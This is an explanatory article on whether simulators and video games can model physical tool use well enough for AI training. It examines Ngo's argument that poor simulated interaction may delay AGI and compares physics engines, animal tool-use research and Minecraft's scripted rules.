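# Simulating physical tool use for AI training, and why video games fall short

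## The claim that simulated worlds are too poor for tool use

Physical simulation for AI training means modelling part of the physical world in software and letting an AI system learn by acting inside the model. Robotics laboratories use it to teach robots to walk, grasp and assemble parts, and it shares some of its software with video games.

Tool use is hard to simulate. To use a tool is to hold or move one object in order to change another object or the surroundings. A camper without a mallet can drive in a tent peg with a stone or the heel of a boot, because only weight, hardness and a decent grip matter. But if a game's designer wrote peg-driving as a rule attached to the mallet, the stone will do nothing. Interaction is *flexible* when its results follow from shape, material and force, so that uses nobody scripted also work.

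Richard Ngo (2020) suggested that the lack of flexible interaction in simulated worlds could help delay artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can handle tasks very different from those it trained on, as people can. The suggestion takes up two sentences of his essay *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development*, on the discussion forum LessWrong. Ngo has worked as a research engineer on the AGI safety team at the AI company DeepMind, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that interviewed him.

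### Agents, environments and engines

An *environment* is the world, task and reward with which an AI system is trained or tested. An *agent* is an AI system that observes an environment and acts in it, and its *policy* is the learned rule it uses to choose actions based on its observations. *Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error against a reward, a number that defines the agent's goal. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most such methods share, in which the agent repeatedly observes the environment's state, takes an action, and then observes the new state and the resulting reward.

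Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same loop in symbols. At step t the agent has an internal state z_t, built up from what it has seen so far, and the policy π picks an action, a_t = π(z_t). The environment sends back an observation, the agent updates its internal state, and the loop repeats. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward from the starting state s₀:

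V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, T is the last step, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes. For the task of driving a nail, the observations might be camera images and joint angles, the actions might be motor commands, and the reward might be the depth of the nail in the wood. The formula does not refer to hammers. Training strengthens any behaviour that raises the total reward, and the environment determines which behaviours can raise it. If only an object labelled "hammer" moves nails, the agent has no reason to learn anything about weight or hardness.

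Developers build such worlds mainly with two kinds of software. A *physics engine* computes how simulated objects move, touch and deform from one *time step*, a short interval of simulated time, to the next. Robotics researchers use physics engines such as MuJoCo and NVIDIA's PhysX. A *game engine* is software for building video games, and it usually combines a fast physics engine with scripted rules. *Using Unity to Help Solve Intelligence* (Ward, Bolt and colleagues, 2020) explains how this works in Unity, a popular commercial game engine that their team at DeepMind adopted for research. Each object in a Unity scene has a set of components. One gives it a shape, another lets a physics simulator control its motion, and another draws it on the screen. Programmers can also write their own components. A designer can therefore decide how much of each object's behaviour comes from physics and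 how much from a script.

Game engines also have to run in real time. When a scene becomes too complex, Unity by default lengthens the interval between frames so that the game still seems to run at normal speed, which makes the simulation somewhat less accurate. Ward and colleagues had to switch this off to make their experiments reproducible. By contrast, they describe MuJoCo as accurate at simulating jointed bodies but weaker at producing realistic images.

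### Why trial and error favours simulation

A policy at the start of training fails nearly all the time. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, that each failure on a real robot takes time and energy, causes wear, and requires people to supervise the machine and put things back where they were. A failed attempt may also break something or leave the robot unable to continue. If the robot drops its hammer behind the bench, for example, training stops until somebody fetches it.

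Researchers divide training into *episodes*, single attempts at a task, and at the start of each one a function call returns the simulated world to a fresh starting state. The simulator can do this in many worlds at once. *Isaac Lab* (NVIDIA, 2025), which describes the company's robot-training software, explains that a user builds one scene and the software copies it into thousands of parallel training environments on a graphics processor. An earlier NVIDIA system that ran both the physics and the learning on a graphics processor cut training times for complex robot tasks from days to hours. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports that some robust policies can be trained in minutes. Nobody gets hurt in a simulation, so a robot can also practise for high-speed collisions and hardware faults that no laboratory would stage on purpose.

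The clearest examples of how far this multiplies experience come from games. To train *AlphaStar* (2019), a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, DeepMind ran many thousands of copies of the game in parallel for 14 days. Each agent played for the equivalent of up to 200 years, or roughly 5,000 times faster than real time.

Training on real hardware is still possible. Gao and colleagues describe SERL, a system that learned assembly, cable routing and moving objects on physical robots, in 25 to 50 minutes per task and with near-perfect success. It needed automated rewards, separate policies to reset the scene, and carefully prepared control software. This approach can teach a robot a particular job, but it would be a slow way to give an agent experience of ten thousand different objects, which is the kind of breadth that the argument about tool use and general intelligence concerns.

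Games gave AI researchers an easy source of training experience long before robotics simulators did, which is one reason researchers relied on them so heavily. Ward and colleagues add that games usually have a clear measure of success, allow direct comparison with human players, and were not designed to suit an AI researcher's theory. As demand grew for more complex tasks, researchers began building new environments on the engines of popular games, such as DeepMind Lab, which runs on the engine of the shooting game Quake III. DeepMind Lab worked well for studying navigation, but Ward and colleagues list its "primitive physics" among the things that limited the experiments it could support.

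Juliani, Berges and colleagues (2018) also criticized existing environments in *Unity*, writing that many had unrealistic visuals, inaccurate physics or tasks of low complexity. They proposed using modern general-purpose game engines, which they considered uniquely suited to the job. They worked for Unity Technologies, which makes such an engine. Dissatisfaction with the physics of research environments was therefore common when Ngo wrote his essay, but he was more pessimistic than these engineers about how much game technology could improve it.

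### The argument from easy and hard paths

Ngo considers a model that could be an AGI if its parameters had the right values. For any training environment, he asks how much better the generally intelligent versions of the model score than the others, and how straightforward the path is by which training would reach them. He pictures both with a *loss landscape*, a surface on which each point is one setting of the parameters and the height is the error on the training task. Training moves downhill in small steps. Even if general intelligence lies at the lowest point, training might never reach it, because it could get stuck in a nearer hollow where a narrow trick works well enough.

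The environment matters so much in this picture because Ngo explicitly assumes that future models and training algorithms will have few strong biases built in. This is in line with computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods exploiting more computing power tend to beat methods that build in researchers' knowledge of the problem. Most of what a model knows would then have to come from its training environment rather than its design.

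Ngo's *easy paths hypothesis* is that in many environments an AGI would dramatically outperform everything else and training could reach it by a favourable route. His *hard paths hypothesis* is that few environments, even among elaborate ones that combine many separate tasks, straightforwardly push training towards general intelligence. If the hard paths hypothesis is right, AGI will need environments with particular features. Ngo mentions some proposed features, including realistic simulation, certain kinds of human feedback, and groups of agents that keep making the task harder for one another.

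He leans towards hard paths, and his main evidence is the history of games. People used to think that playing chess at the highest level would take general intelligence, but the program Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that Deep Blue's approach could not carry over to other problems without a great deal of human work. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), the board game Go was then considered a hallmark of human intelligence and creativity, safe from machines for at least another decade, until DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016.

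Silver and colleagues then built AlphaZero, a single algorithm that reached superhuman play in chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi within 24 hours, starting from random moves and the rules. They still trained a separate copy for each game. StarCraft seemed richer than these board games, with about 10²⁶ legal actions at a typical moment. In January 2019, AlphaStar played one of the game's three races, on one map. By October, DeepMind (2019) had a version that played all three, with a separate neural network for each.

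Some of that narrowness was a choice. DeepMind kept to one race at first to save training time, and said the same procedure would work for the others. Using separate networks does not prove that one network could not have learned everything. Ngo's point still holds, since it does not depend on the number of networks. AI systems reached world-class play in each of these games without gaining general intelligence, contrary to what people had expected.

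Ngo's explanation is that training rewards a model for its performance on specific tasks, and researchers have no principled way to reward it for doing well on tasks outside its training. They can add more tasks, but never anything near the full range an AGI would face. They can also use *regularisation*, techniques that discourage a model from fitting its training examples too closely. He expected these to help, but thought nobody understood how far they could turn a hard-path environment into an easy one.

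### From dexterous fingers to video games

Humans became generally intelligent in surroundings that no one designed for that purpose, which seems to be a counterexample. Ngo replies that this is weak evidence of how common such surroundings are, because anyone able to raise the question must have arisen in surroundings that produced general intelligence, however rare they are.

He then lists what might have been special about the human case. The list, which he calls incomplete, includes life in large groups, cooked meat, coordinated hunting, sexual selection, long childhoods, teaching, the detection of people who break norms, a capable voice, sharp senses and dexterous fingers. If general intelligence needed most of these together, designing an environment that has the same effect will be tricky.

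The idea can be extended with a thought experiment in which an animal species is given as many neurons as a human has, without any increase in the size, weight or energy use of its brain. Its body then stays the same while its brain evolves for a hundred million years or so. Ngo expects that most species would gain extra narrow skills but never develop advanced mathematics or discover scientific laws. Many are too solitary to benefit enough from communication, and others have bodies that cannot handle complex tools, so a cleverer brain would be of little use to them.

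Unlike evolution, AI developers can design an environment deliberately, and some features are easy to supply. For example, a model trained on gigabytes of text does not have to invent language. Ngo thought other features would be harder to supply, and his first example was tool use. Animals may not have advanced further partly because they lack appendages flexible enough to benefit from general tool use. Designers could give an artificial agent any hands they liked, but the agent would also need a world that responds to what those hands do. Ngo expected that "implementing flexible interactions in simulations will be very difficult" and added that "even state-of-the-art video games are far from supporting this."

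He names no game or physics engine, does not define flexible interaction, and does not say whether the obstacle is the physics, the computing power required or the labour of building the scenes. He then gives a different example, that a model might need thousands or millions of sample theories before it learned to reason scientifically in a general way. He uses both examples to support the broader claim that some useful features of an environment will be hard to identify or to build. That claim could be true even if the one about tool use were false, and poor simulation of tools would not by itself establish hard paths.

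Ngo also said he was still very uncertain. He found the hard paths hypothesis plausible and took it as a reason to expect AGI somewhat later than one otherwise would. He soon made a small concession in the discussion under the essay.

### Three questions inside the claim

Whether a simulator can represent the physics of tool use depends on how closely its equations match measurements of real events, such as a knife going through bread or a screwdriver slipping out of a worn screw. The answer may differ from one tool to another. The match doesn't have to be perfect, since the policy in *SimToolReal* (2026) learned in simulation on invented tool-like shapes and then handled real markers and hammers.

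Whether such worlds can be fast and varied enough for training depends on engineering and cost. A program that correctly simulated every fibre of a fraying rope, but took an hour to compute each second, would be nearly useless for reinforcement learning. Even a fast simulator needs varied content. Thousands of copies of one scene with one hammer give an agent a lot of practice with that hammer, but a person or program still has to supply the other objects, the tasks and the rewards.

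Good physics in a simulator would not settle whether AI progress depends on simulated tool use. Ngo's argument holds only if tool use helped push human ancestors towards general intelligence and AI systems have no easier way to get the same benefit, for instance from text. The answer may also depend on the kind of progress. A robot that repairs plumbing has to handle pipes and wrenches however human intelligence arose, while a system that proves theorems or writes software may never need to.

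## What tool use demands of a simulated world

Researchers who study animals have argued for decades about what counts as using a tool. The most influential definition comes from *Animal Tool Behavior*, a catalogue by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck. By this definition, an animal uses a tool when it holds and manipulates an external object to change the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself. The animal must also be responsible for orienting the tool properly.

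Much of this wording is there to handle awkward cases, and *Robot tool use* (Qin, Brawer and Scassellati, 2023) discusses several of them. Dropping a stone on an egg counts as tool use, but pounding a fruit against a tree does not, because the animal can't pick up the tree. Beck wanted to exclude a rat that presses a lever in a laboratory box without understanding the connection to its food. His original definition also required the tool to be loose, which ruled out a stick still attached to its tree, but the later revision allows it.

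In *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021) consider even the revised definition too broad to be useful. They favour a narrower category called *tooling*, in which the animal grasps an object and uses it to make and control mechanical contact with a target. Throwing and dropping don't qualify, since the animal has lost control by the time the object lands. Of the 201 kinds of tool use in the catalogue, only 81 count as tooling. The broader definition suits a discussion of simulators, because a simulator must also model the physics of a thrown stone. But tooling involves sustained contact that the agent keeps adjusting, which is especially hard to simulate.

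### Standard use, improvisation and toolmaking

Some animals use tools in only one way. Antlions throw sand at their prey, and the behaviour hardly varies across the species. A young chimpanzee learns to crack nuts by watching its parents, and varies its technique from nut to nut. Qin and colleagues make a similar distinction for robots. A robot programmed to cut pizza with one particular knife only has to repeat a motion. To pour from an unfamiliar mug, a robot has to adapt what it has learned about other mugs. To drive a nail with the handle of a screwdriver, it has to identify which features of a hammer make it suitable for driving nails and find them in an object made for something else.

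Toolmaking goes further, since the agent changes or combines objects to make a new tool. Wild chimpanzees in Tanzania strip plants to make probes, push the probes into termite mounds and eat the termites that bite them. *Engineering skills in the manufacture of tools by wild chimpanzees* (Pascual-Garrido, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) measured the *flexural rigidity*, or resistance to bending, of such plants. It equals E × I, where E is the stiffness of the material and I depends on the size and shape of the rod's cross-section. Probes from the plant species that chimpanzees use were 51% less rigid than probes from species they ignore. A flexible probe can probably follow the bends of a termite tunnel where a stiff one would jam.

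Scripted rules are enough for standard tool use, and they can cover improvisation if the designer lists every possible substitute. Such a list doesn't work for toolmaking, because the agent may make an object the designer never thought of.

### Driving a tent peg without a hammer

The tent peg problem comes from *Rapid trial-and-error learning with simulation supports flexible tool use and physical reasoning* (Allen, Smith and Tenenbaum, 2019). The camper chooses a rock over pinecones and water bottles, and tries a different grip or a heavier rock if the first attempt fails. Most people would choose the rock at a glance, but a simulator has to compute the physical differences that make it better.

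When an object of mass m moving at speed v stops in a time Δt, the average force of the blow is F = mv/Δt. Suppose the ground holds the peg with a force of 500 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-kilogram person, and the camper swings each object at 5 metres per second. The numbers below are illustrative and leave out the mass of the arm.

| Object | Mass | Time to stop | Average force | Does the peg move? |
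|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1 kg | 1 ms | 5,000 N | Yes |
| Pinecone | 0.03 kg | 10 ms | 15 N | No |
| Full plastic bottle | 0.5 kg | 10 ms | 250 N | No |
| Same bottle, frozen | 0.5 kg | 1 ms | 2,500 N | Yes |

The bottle has half the mass of the rock but delivers a twentieth of the force, because it is soft and gives way slowly. Hardness therefore matters as much as mass. The rock's kinetic energy, ½mv², is 12.5 joules, which can push the peg at most 2.5 centimetres against 500 newtons of resistance, so the camper needs several blows.

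Whether the peg goes in also depends on the rest of the scene. A flat face on the rock pushes the peg straight down, while a rounded face may slide off or bend it. The camper's fingers need enough friction to stop the rock from twisting on impact. The ground usually resists more as the peg goes deeper, and a buried stone may stop it completely. Tools can also break. The pinecone crumbles, soft sandstone splits, and a burst bottle loses the water that gave it most of its mass.

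An experiment with chimpanzees suggests that several of these properties act together. Schrauf, Call and colleagues (2012), in *Do Chimpanzees Use Weight to Select Hammer Tools?*, gave six captive chimpanzees macadamia nuts and three metal blocks that looked identical but weighed 300, 600 and 1,200 grams. The heaviest block took the fewest strikes, but five of the six animals needed more strikes on average with the 600-gram block than with the 300-gram one. When the researchers switched to spheres of the same weights, all six did better with the middle weight than with the lightest. The blocks had been awkward to hold and to line up with the nut, which may explain the difference, although the animals had also had more practice by the time they got the spheres. A simulator that rated hammers by weight alone would have wrongly predicted that the 600-gram block would take fewer strikes than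 the 300-gram one.

### Five requirements

The tent peg example suggests five things that a simulated world needs if it is to support flexible tool use.

- It has to compute contact forces: how hard two objects press or strike, for how long, and whether they slip. Physics engines use various numerical methods for this.
- What an object can do has to follow from its shape, so that any hard, flat surface of the right size will drive a peg. *A²-VLA* (2026), a system for adapting robots to new tools, depends on this. It rebuilds a demonstrated task in simulation, swaps in another tool and tests which part of the tool does the job.
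- Materials have to bend, crush, split and spill, and the changes have to last, so that a cracked rock is still cracked at the next blow.
- Objects have to work together in combinations that nobody scripted. With 1,000 kinds of object there are 999,000 ordered pairs of tool and target, even before counting the ways to hold each tool. A designer can't write a rule for each pair, but general rules of contact cover them all.
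- The agent has to sense touch and force.

This last requirement is easy to overlook because a person watching a simulation on a screen doesn't notice when it is missing. As Gao and colleagues point out, an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. A small push can reveal more. In the last of Schrauf and colleagues' experiments, which used spheres of 200, 800 and 1,400 grams, chimpanzees exchanged a lighter sphere for a heavier one ten times before striking a blow, apparently because they had felt the first sphere's weight when they lifted it. They made the opposite exchange three times.

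Holding a tool also removes some of this information, since its tip has no nerves. Colbourne and colleagues describe experiments in which great apes had to move food through a maze with traps. Among apes new to such tasks, those using their fingers learned to avoid the traps, but only a few of those using a stick did. One explanation is that the stick users could not feel the surfaces.

Simulated touch can be good enough to learn from, at least for people. *Analogous adaptations in speed, impulse and endpoint stiffness* compared people who practised inserting a real tool into a fixture with people who used a virtual tool and a device that fed forces back to the hand. Both groups became faster and gentler at comparable rates. But the study tested only one well-defined task, and according to the paper, few simulators recreate the forces of real tool use.

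Even in a world that meets all five requirements, an agent may learn what a tool looks like rather than what it is for. *HumanoidToolBench* (2026) tested seven policies for humanoid robots and recorded separately whether each could lift a suitable tool and whether it could then finish the task. The policies were sensitive to unfamiliar-looking tools. This suggests that they had partly learned the appearance of the training tools, which would not much help a camper choose between a rock and a pinecone.

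### The Virtual Tools game

Allen and colleagues built a game to study improvisation without the difficulties of gripping and moving a tool. The player sees a two-dimensional scene of blocks, balls, ramps and containers, along with three unfamiliar shapes that serve as tools. The goal is to get a red object into a green area. The player chooses one tool and places it somewhere in the scene. The physics simulation then starts, everything that can move begins to fall, and the player can only watch. After a failure, the player may reset the scene and try again.

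Some of the 30 levels require launching a ball, for instance by dropping a block on a catapult, and others require propping up a platform or blocking a falling object. Twelve of the first 20 levels form six pairs of nearly identical scenes, in which a small change makes the obvious solution fail. In one pair, the ball has to land in a container in the first version and on the floor in the second.

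The researchers recruited 94 people online, gave each of them 14 levels, and counted only solutions found within two minutes. On average, people solved 81% of the levels and made about 4.5 attempts per level. Success rates ranged from 31% on the hardest level to 100% on the easiest. People often began with a plausible idea, saw it fail, and then refined it or switched to another.

To explain this, Allen and colleagues proposed a model called "Sample, Simulate, Update". It samples an action by picking a movable object and placing a tool above or below it, which avoids wasting time on placements that touch nothing. It then simulates the action four times in a physics engine with random errors in how objects bounce, since people also predict collisions imprecisely. Each simulation gets a score:

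r = 1 − (closest distance to the goal with the tool) / (closest distance without it)

A score of 1 means that the red object reached the goal, and 0 means that the tool made no difference. The model averages the four scores and tries the action for real if the average is high enough. If it has considered five actions without trying any, it tries the best one so far. It then uses both the simulated and real attempts to update how likely it is to choose each tool and position.

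The researchers compared this with versions that lacked one component and with a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that learned to estimate the reward of each possible action from images of the screen. The network trained on 4,500 randomly generated levels based on five of the original designs and could also adjust its choices during each test level. Another version, "parameter tuning", learned about the objects' density, friction and bounciness without updating its preferences about actions. The models had ten attempts per level. The results for the first 20 levels come from an extended preprint, *The Tools Challenge*.

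| Player | Levels solved | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 4.5 |
| Full model | 77% | 4.2 |
| Without updating | 69% | 5.4 |
| Parameter tuning | 65% | 5.7 |
| Without sensible first guesses | 61% | 5.6 |
| Without simulation | 59% | 5.2 |
| Deep Q-network | 34% | 7.5 |
| Random guessing | 32% | 8.9 |

The full model also had difficulty with roughly the same levels as people did. This held without retuning when 50 new people played the other ten levels.

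The Q-network barely beat random guessing. During training it learned to launch objects but did not also learn that some levels need a support from below. Allen and colleagues concluded that practice on similar levels does not easily produce a general strategy. However, the comparison was uneven, because the full model started with a slightly noisy copy of the game's own physics engine, while the network had to learn everything from images. The version without simulation, which differed from the network mainly in its sensible first guesses, still solved 59%. Much of the network's deficit therefore came from poor first guesses, and adding the simulator accounts for the rise from 59% to 77%.

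Later work also suggests that the narrow training was part of the problem. *Kinetix* (2024) trained an agent on billions of interactions in randomly generated tasks, also in a two-dimensional physics world. The agent then solved many human-designed tasks without further training. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023) reported that nobody had yet proposed a machine-learning solution for the Virtual Tools game. *ICPRL* (2026) reports that specialised reinforcement learning methods do much better than general-purpose models on PHYRE, a similar set of puzzles.

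### What a flat world leaves out

A two-dimensional world of rigid shapes can test whether an agent chooses an object for its shape and foresees a chain of collisions. It also meets the requirement for unscripted combinations. One participant, for example, discovered that a tool could swing around a ledge and hit the ball from the side. Such a world takes little compute to run and is easy to vary.

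But the player lets go of the tool before anything moves, so the game contains no tooling in Colbourne and colleagues' sense. The player never physically grips a tool, feels its weight or corrects a movement halfway. Allen and colleagues list other omissions, including sequences of actions, a larger choice of tools, and toolmaking. The objects also hardly differ in density, friction or bounciness. A rock and a pinecone with the same outline would behave almost identically, so the game could not reproduce the tent peg problem that its creators use to introduce it.

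### How much detail is enough

These omissions did not harm the game, because its puzzles did not depend on what was left out. Precise physics was also unnecessary, since the full model did nearly as well as people despite errors in its collisions. Tuning the simulator's parameters did no better than keeping them fixed, and people showed no sign of refining their ideas about the game's physics. Allen and colleagues suggest that extra precision had little value in this game, but they would expect people to revise their beliefs if an object turned out to be abnormally heavy or glued down.

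A simulator only has to be accurate in the ways that affect the task, so a developer who knows the task can leave out the rest. A nut-cracking simulator needs to model a hammer's weight and grip but could ignore the stiffness of twigs, which matters a great deal for termite fishing. A developer might therefore start by listing the physical actions that make up paid work, and then model those well.

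Open-ended tool use has no fixed list of physical properties to simulate. Qin and colleagues point out that a vacuum cleaner can also serve as a rake or a hammer. To support cleaning, a simulator has to model airflow and dust accurately. Raking requires the machine's length and outline, and hammering requires its mass and the strength of its casing. If the developer leaves out a property, the agent can't discover the uses that depend on it. For example, a camper can make a hammer by leaving a water bottle outside on a freezing night, but a simulated camper can do this only if the developer included temperature.

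## How video games handle objects and where interaction stops

Game developers usually leave out most of these physical properties. They decide in advance what each object can do and store this as data, which the program looks up when a player uses the object.

A game runs in a loop that processes input, updates the game's state and redraws the graphics in each frame, as *Towards VEsNA, a Framework for Managing Virtual Environments via Natural Language Agents* (2022) explains for Unity. Suppose a player hits a tree with an axe. The program registers the button press, finds whatever is in front of the player, and checks whether a rule connects axes with trees. If one does, it subtracts a number from the tree's remaining strength and plays an animation of a swing. When the strength reaches zero, it replaces the tree with a pile of logs. The animation shows a blade cutting into a trunk, but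 the result does not depend on the blade's weight or sharpness.

### Mining stone with a pickaxe

In Minecraft, players dig up and rearrange cubic blocks. According to its release notes, the game defines a tool's behaviour as a list of rules. Each rule names some blocks and can set the tool's mining speed for them. It can also mark the tool as correct for those blocks, and some blocks leave nothing to collect without the correct tool. Another number sets how much durability the tool loses with each block mined. The definition doesn't include the tool's shape or mass. The game's other main edition works similarly. A sample tool in Microsoft's *minecraft:digger* has a speed of 6 on wood and 2 on coal ore.

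docs.rs' *mining.rs*, code from an open-source project that reproduces the game's rules, gives the calculation:

progress per tick = speed / (hardness × d)

A tick is a twentieth of a second, and d is 30 for the correct tool and 100 for anything else. The block breaks when the progress adds up to 1. Stone has a hardness of 1.5, according to a bug report, mojira.dev's *the "speed" for the tool component is broken*, and Minecraft Maps' *Mining Speed Calculator* lists the speeds of the different pickaxes. Together they give these times for one block of stone:

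| Held item | Speed | d | Ticks | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hand | 1 | 100 | 150 | 7.5 s |
| Iron sword | 1 | 100 | 150 | 7.5 s |
| Wooden pickaxe | 2 | 30 | 23 | 1.15 s |
| Stone pickaxe | 4 | 30 | 12 | 0.6 s |
| Diamond pickaxe | 8 | 30 | 6 | 0.3 s |
| Golden pickaxe | 12 | 30 | 4 | 0.2 s |

Gold is a soft metal, but Minecraft's golden pickaxe is the fastest because a designer set its speed that way. An iron sword or an anvil breaks stone no faster than a fist. A player who is off the ground mines at a fifth of the normal speed. A pickaxe keeps its shape and speed until its durability runs out, and then it disappears.

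A physical simulation of the same act would start with the pull of the player's hands, which accelerates the head of the pickaxe. It would then calculate the force of the blow as it does for the rock and the tent peg. The pressure depends on the shape of the tip. A force of 5,000 newtons, the same as the rock's, produces 200 megapascals on a tip of 25 square millimetres, which can crack many kinds of rock. On a flat face a hundred times as large, it produces only 2 megapascals, which will crack hardly any. The simulator would also have to work out where the crack runs, how large a chip comes off, how much the tip wears, and whether the handle twists in the player's grip.

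In a physical simulation, nobody would have to write a rule for the anvil, because one of its corners would chip the stone for the same reason that the pickaxe does. Minecraft's rule takes far less computation, at a couple of divisions per tick, and it gives the same result every time.

### Shortcuts for shape, weight and breakage

Even games that use a physics engine usually give it a simpler shape than the one players see, often a box, a capsule or another *convex* shape, meaning one without dents or holes. A convex version of a mug is solid across the top, so nothing can go into it, and the handle has no gap for a finger or a hook. Developers can build a hollow object from several convex pieces, but each piece adds computing work, so they tend to do this only for objects whose hollows matter to the game.

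Once a character picks up a tool, most games stop treating it as a separate physical object. The program attaches the tool to the hand and moves the two together, so the tool can't slip or twist. In Minecraft, the hand is a storage slot, and an item's bonuses apply while it's in that slot.

Other belongings go into an *inventory*, a list of items and quantities. A Minecraft player has 36 slots that each hold up to 64 blocks of stone, so the player can carry 2,304 blocks. If a block is a cubic metre, that is about 6,000 tonnes. Few people would enjoy the game if they had to make a separate trip for every stone, but weight and bulk often decide which tools people bring to a real job.

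Crafting recipes take the place of toolmaking. The program compares the items a player has laid out with a stored list and, if they match a recipe, replaces them with the product. For example, nine blocks of sulfur make one block of "potent sulfur". The player doesn't shape or join anything, so an axe can't turn out badly balanced or have a loose head.

Games usually represent wear as a counter. Minecraft stores an item's maximum damage and its current damage, and an item with no maximum set can't be damaged. A real knife with a broken tip can still serve as a scraper or a screwdriver, but a counter can't represent this.

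Objects that shatter in games often break along cuts an artist made beforehand. Dennis Gustafsson, the creator of the demolition game Teardown, explains why in the 80 Level interview *Teardown Developer Breaks Down Multiplayer and Voxel Destruction Tech*. Most games represent an object only as a surface, with no information about the inside. Cutting that surface during play causes numerical errors, and the pieces may lack the convex shapes that physics engines require. Developers therefore typically settle for *pre-fractured* objects, so a vase breaks into the same shards whether a bullet hits its rim or its base.

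Much of the scenery in video games never moves. In Minecraft, players can't mine a block with a hardness of −1, whatever they hold. Most breakable blocks don't fall when unsupported, so if a player removes the trunk of a tree, the upper part stays in the air.

### Why designers cannot list every use

A designer could in principle close each of these gaps with another rule. Linxi's *Minecraft Items*, an unofficial catalogue, lists 1,537 items in version 26.2 of the game, released in 2026. Using any item on any other gives 1,537 × 1,536 = 2,360,832 ordered pairs. A designer who wrote one rule a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 20 years to cover them all.

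That estimate allows only one action per pair. Marino's *Modern Video Games as a Testbed for Developing Generalist AI Agents* groups what players do with objects in commercial games under verbs such as equip, activate, mine and craft. Ten possible actions per pair would raise the designer's task to nearly 200 years. Using three items together would give about 3.6 billion ordered combinations.

By comparison, Linxi's *Minecraft Recipes* lists 3,014 recipe variants. There are almost 800 pairs for every recipe, though the comparison is rough because recipes are only one kind of rule and many use more than two items. Most pairs, such as a carrot and a door, are useless and don't need a rule. But it is hard to know in advance which pairs are useful, since improvisation often means finding a use that nobody expected.

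Designers reduce the work by sorting objects into categories. A single Minecraft rule can cover every block with the tag "mineable/pickaxe". If designers sorted all 1,537 items into 20 categories, they would need only 400 rules for one action, including rules for using one item on another in the same category. But everything in a category then behaves alike. A rule for stones can't distinguish a flat stone that drives a tent peg from a round one that slides off it, unless designers divide the category again.

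### The time limit for each frame

Simulating general laws of physics would make the lists unnecessary, but the calculations take time. A game that shows 60 frames a second has about 16.7 milliseconds to compute each one. Physics has to share that time with graphics, which often need much of the same hardware, and with sound, computer-controlled characters and network messages.

In the tent peg example, the rock stopped in about a millisecond. A frame lasts nearly 17 milliseconds, so a simulation that advances once per frame can compute the state before and after the blow, but not how the force rises and falls in between. Dividing the blow into ten steps would mean simulating 0.1 milliseconds at a time, or about 167 steps per frame. The computer would have to finish each step in less than 0.1 milliseconds to leave any time for graphics. Game engines commonly avoid such small steps by treating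 a hard collision as an instant change in speed.

AI training does not have the same limit. Ward and colleagues explain that game developers want every frame to arrive promptly, whereas researchers want as much total experience as possible from their computers. Speeding up or slowing down the simulated world doesn't affect a learning algorithm. DeepMind's team ran many copies of Unity at once and by default advanced the world by 33 milliseconds per update. In a test where an agent collected apples and avoided lemons, 16 copies on a desktop computer produced 6,788 frames a second without using the graphics processor, or about 226 times real time across all the copies. A researcher could give up some of this speed for more detailed physics, but a game developer can't because a human player is waiting.

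Ward and colleagues found the worlds in older game engines limited, although many of these engines were built for slower computers and ran extremely fast on modern ones. DeepMind Lab had primitive physics and offered only a first-person view. Malmo, a research platform based on Minecraft, represented its world in a uniform way, which made it easier to transfer skills between tasks but limited the kinds of interaction researchers could study.

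They said they chose Unity partly for its more realistic physics. The engine made richer interaction possible, but developers still had to build it, and the environments they presented in 2020 contained little tool use. In one, the agent placed and glued blocks in a flat world, and in another it picked up and moved cubes on a grid. Others tested memory or required the agent to interact with objects to reach an apple.

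### Why developers often prefer rules

Games use scripted rules partly because they make design easier, so faster computers alone would not make games more physical. A locked door is not much of an obstacle if the player can knock down the wall next to it. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *How Teardown made a great game from destruction*, Gustafsson says that it is very hard to design anything around a world that players can destroy completely, even though people expect more destruction always to be better. Teardown was a driving game, a survival simulation and a stealth game before its developers settled on heists.

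Physical freedom also produces bugs. *Tunes of the Kingdom* (Dohta, Takayama and Osada, 2024), a conference talk, discusses how Nintendo built *The Legend of Zelda: Tears of the Kingdom* around physics. In the game, players can glue all kinds of objects together. *How Nintendo did the impossible with Tears of the Kingdom's physics system* (Francis, 2024) reports that early versions also contained gates and gears that followed hand-made animations. These moved as if they had infinite mass, since nothing could push back on them. If a player wedged something solid under a closing gate, the animation still required the gate to reach the ground, which it couldn't do without passing through the object, so the simulation failed. Takahiro Takayama, the lead physics programmer, recalled colleagues reporting that things had broken or gone flying.

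Network play is harder still because every player's computer has to show the same world. One method sends only the players' inputs, and each computer calculates the results itself. This works only if every machine gets exactly the same results. Gaffer On Games' *Networked Physics in Virtual Reality* rules the method out for PhysX, the physics engine in Unity, partly because PhysX does not guarantee identical results.

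*Teardown multiplayer* (2026), a post on Gustafsson's Voxagon blog, describes how much work it took to keep the destruction in Teardown in sync between players. A 2021 experiment sent data on every altered part of the world, which overloaded the connection whenever a large object broke. The finished version sends short commands, such as cutting a hole at particular coordinates, and every computer carries them out in the same order. It sends positions and speeds separately, and each computer uses them to correct its own simulation. When someone joins late, their computer has to replay the earlier commands, so the game stops admitting players after too much destruction.

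Other developers have switched physics off where it caused problems. The developers of LEGO Voyagers, a 2025 game for two players, told Unity that pure physics wasn't reliable enough over a network for fast events such as catapult shots, so they used predetermined trajectories.

Players rarely demand more realistic physics. In *Noita*, an interview about the game, Petri Purho mentions that its grass grows, its water freezes and its corpses decompose. The developers spent little time on these slow changes because players seldom notice them. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Noita devs on how to make a fun game*, Purho's standard for water was that it should look like water and run at 60 frames per second. An agent learning to bail out a boat would also need the water to have the right weight and resistance.

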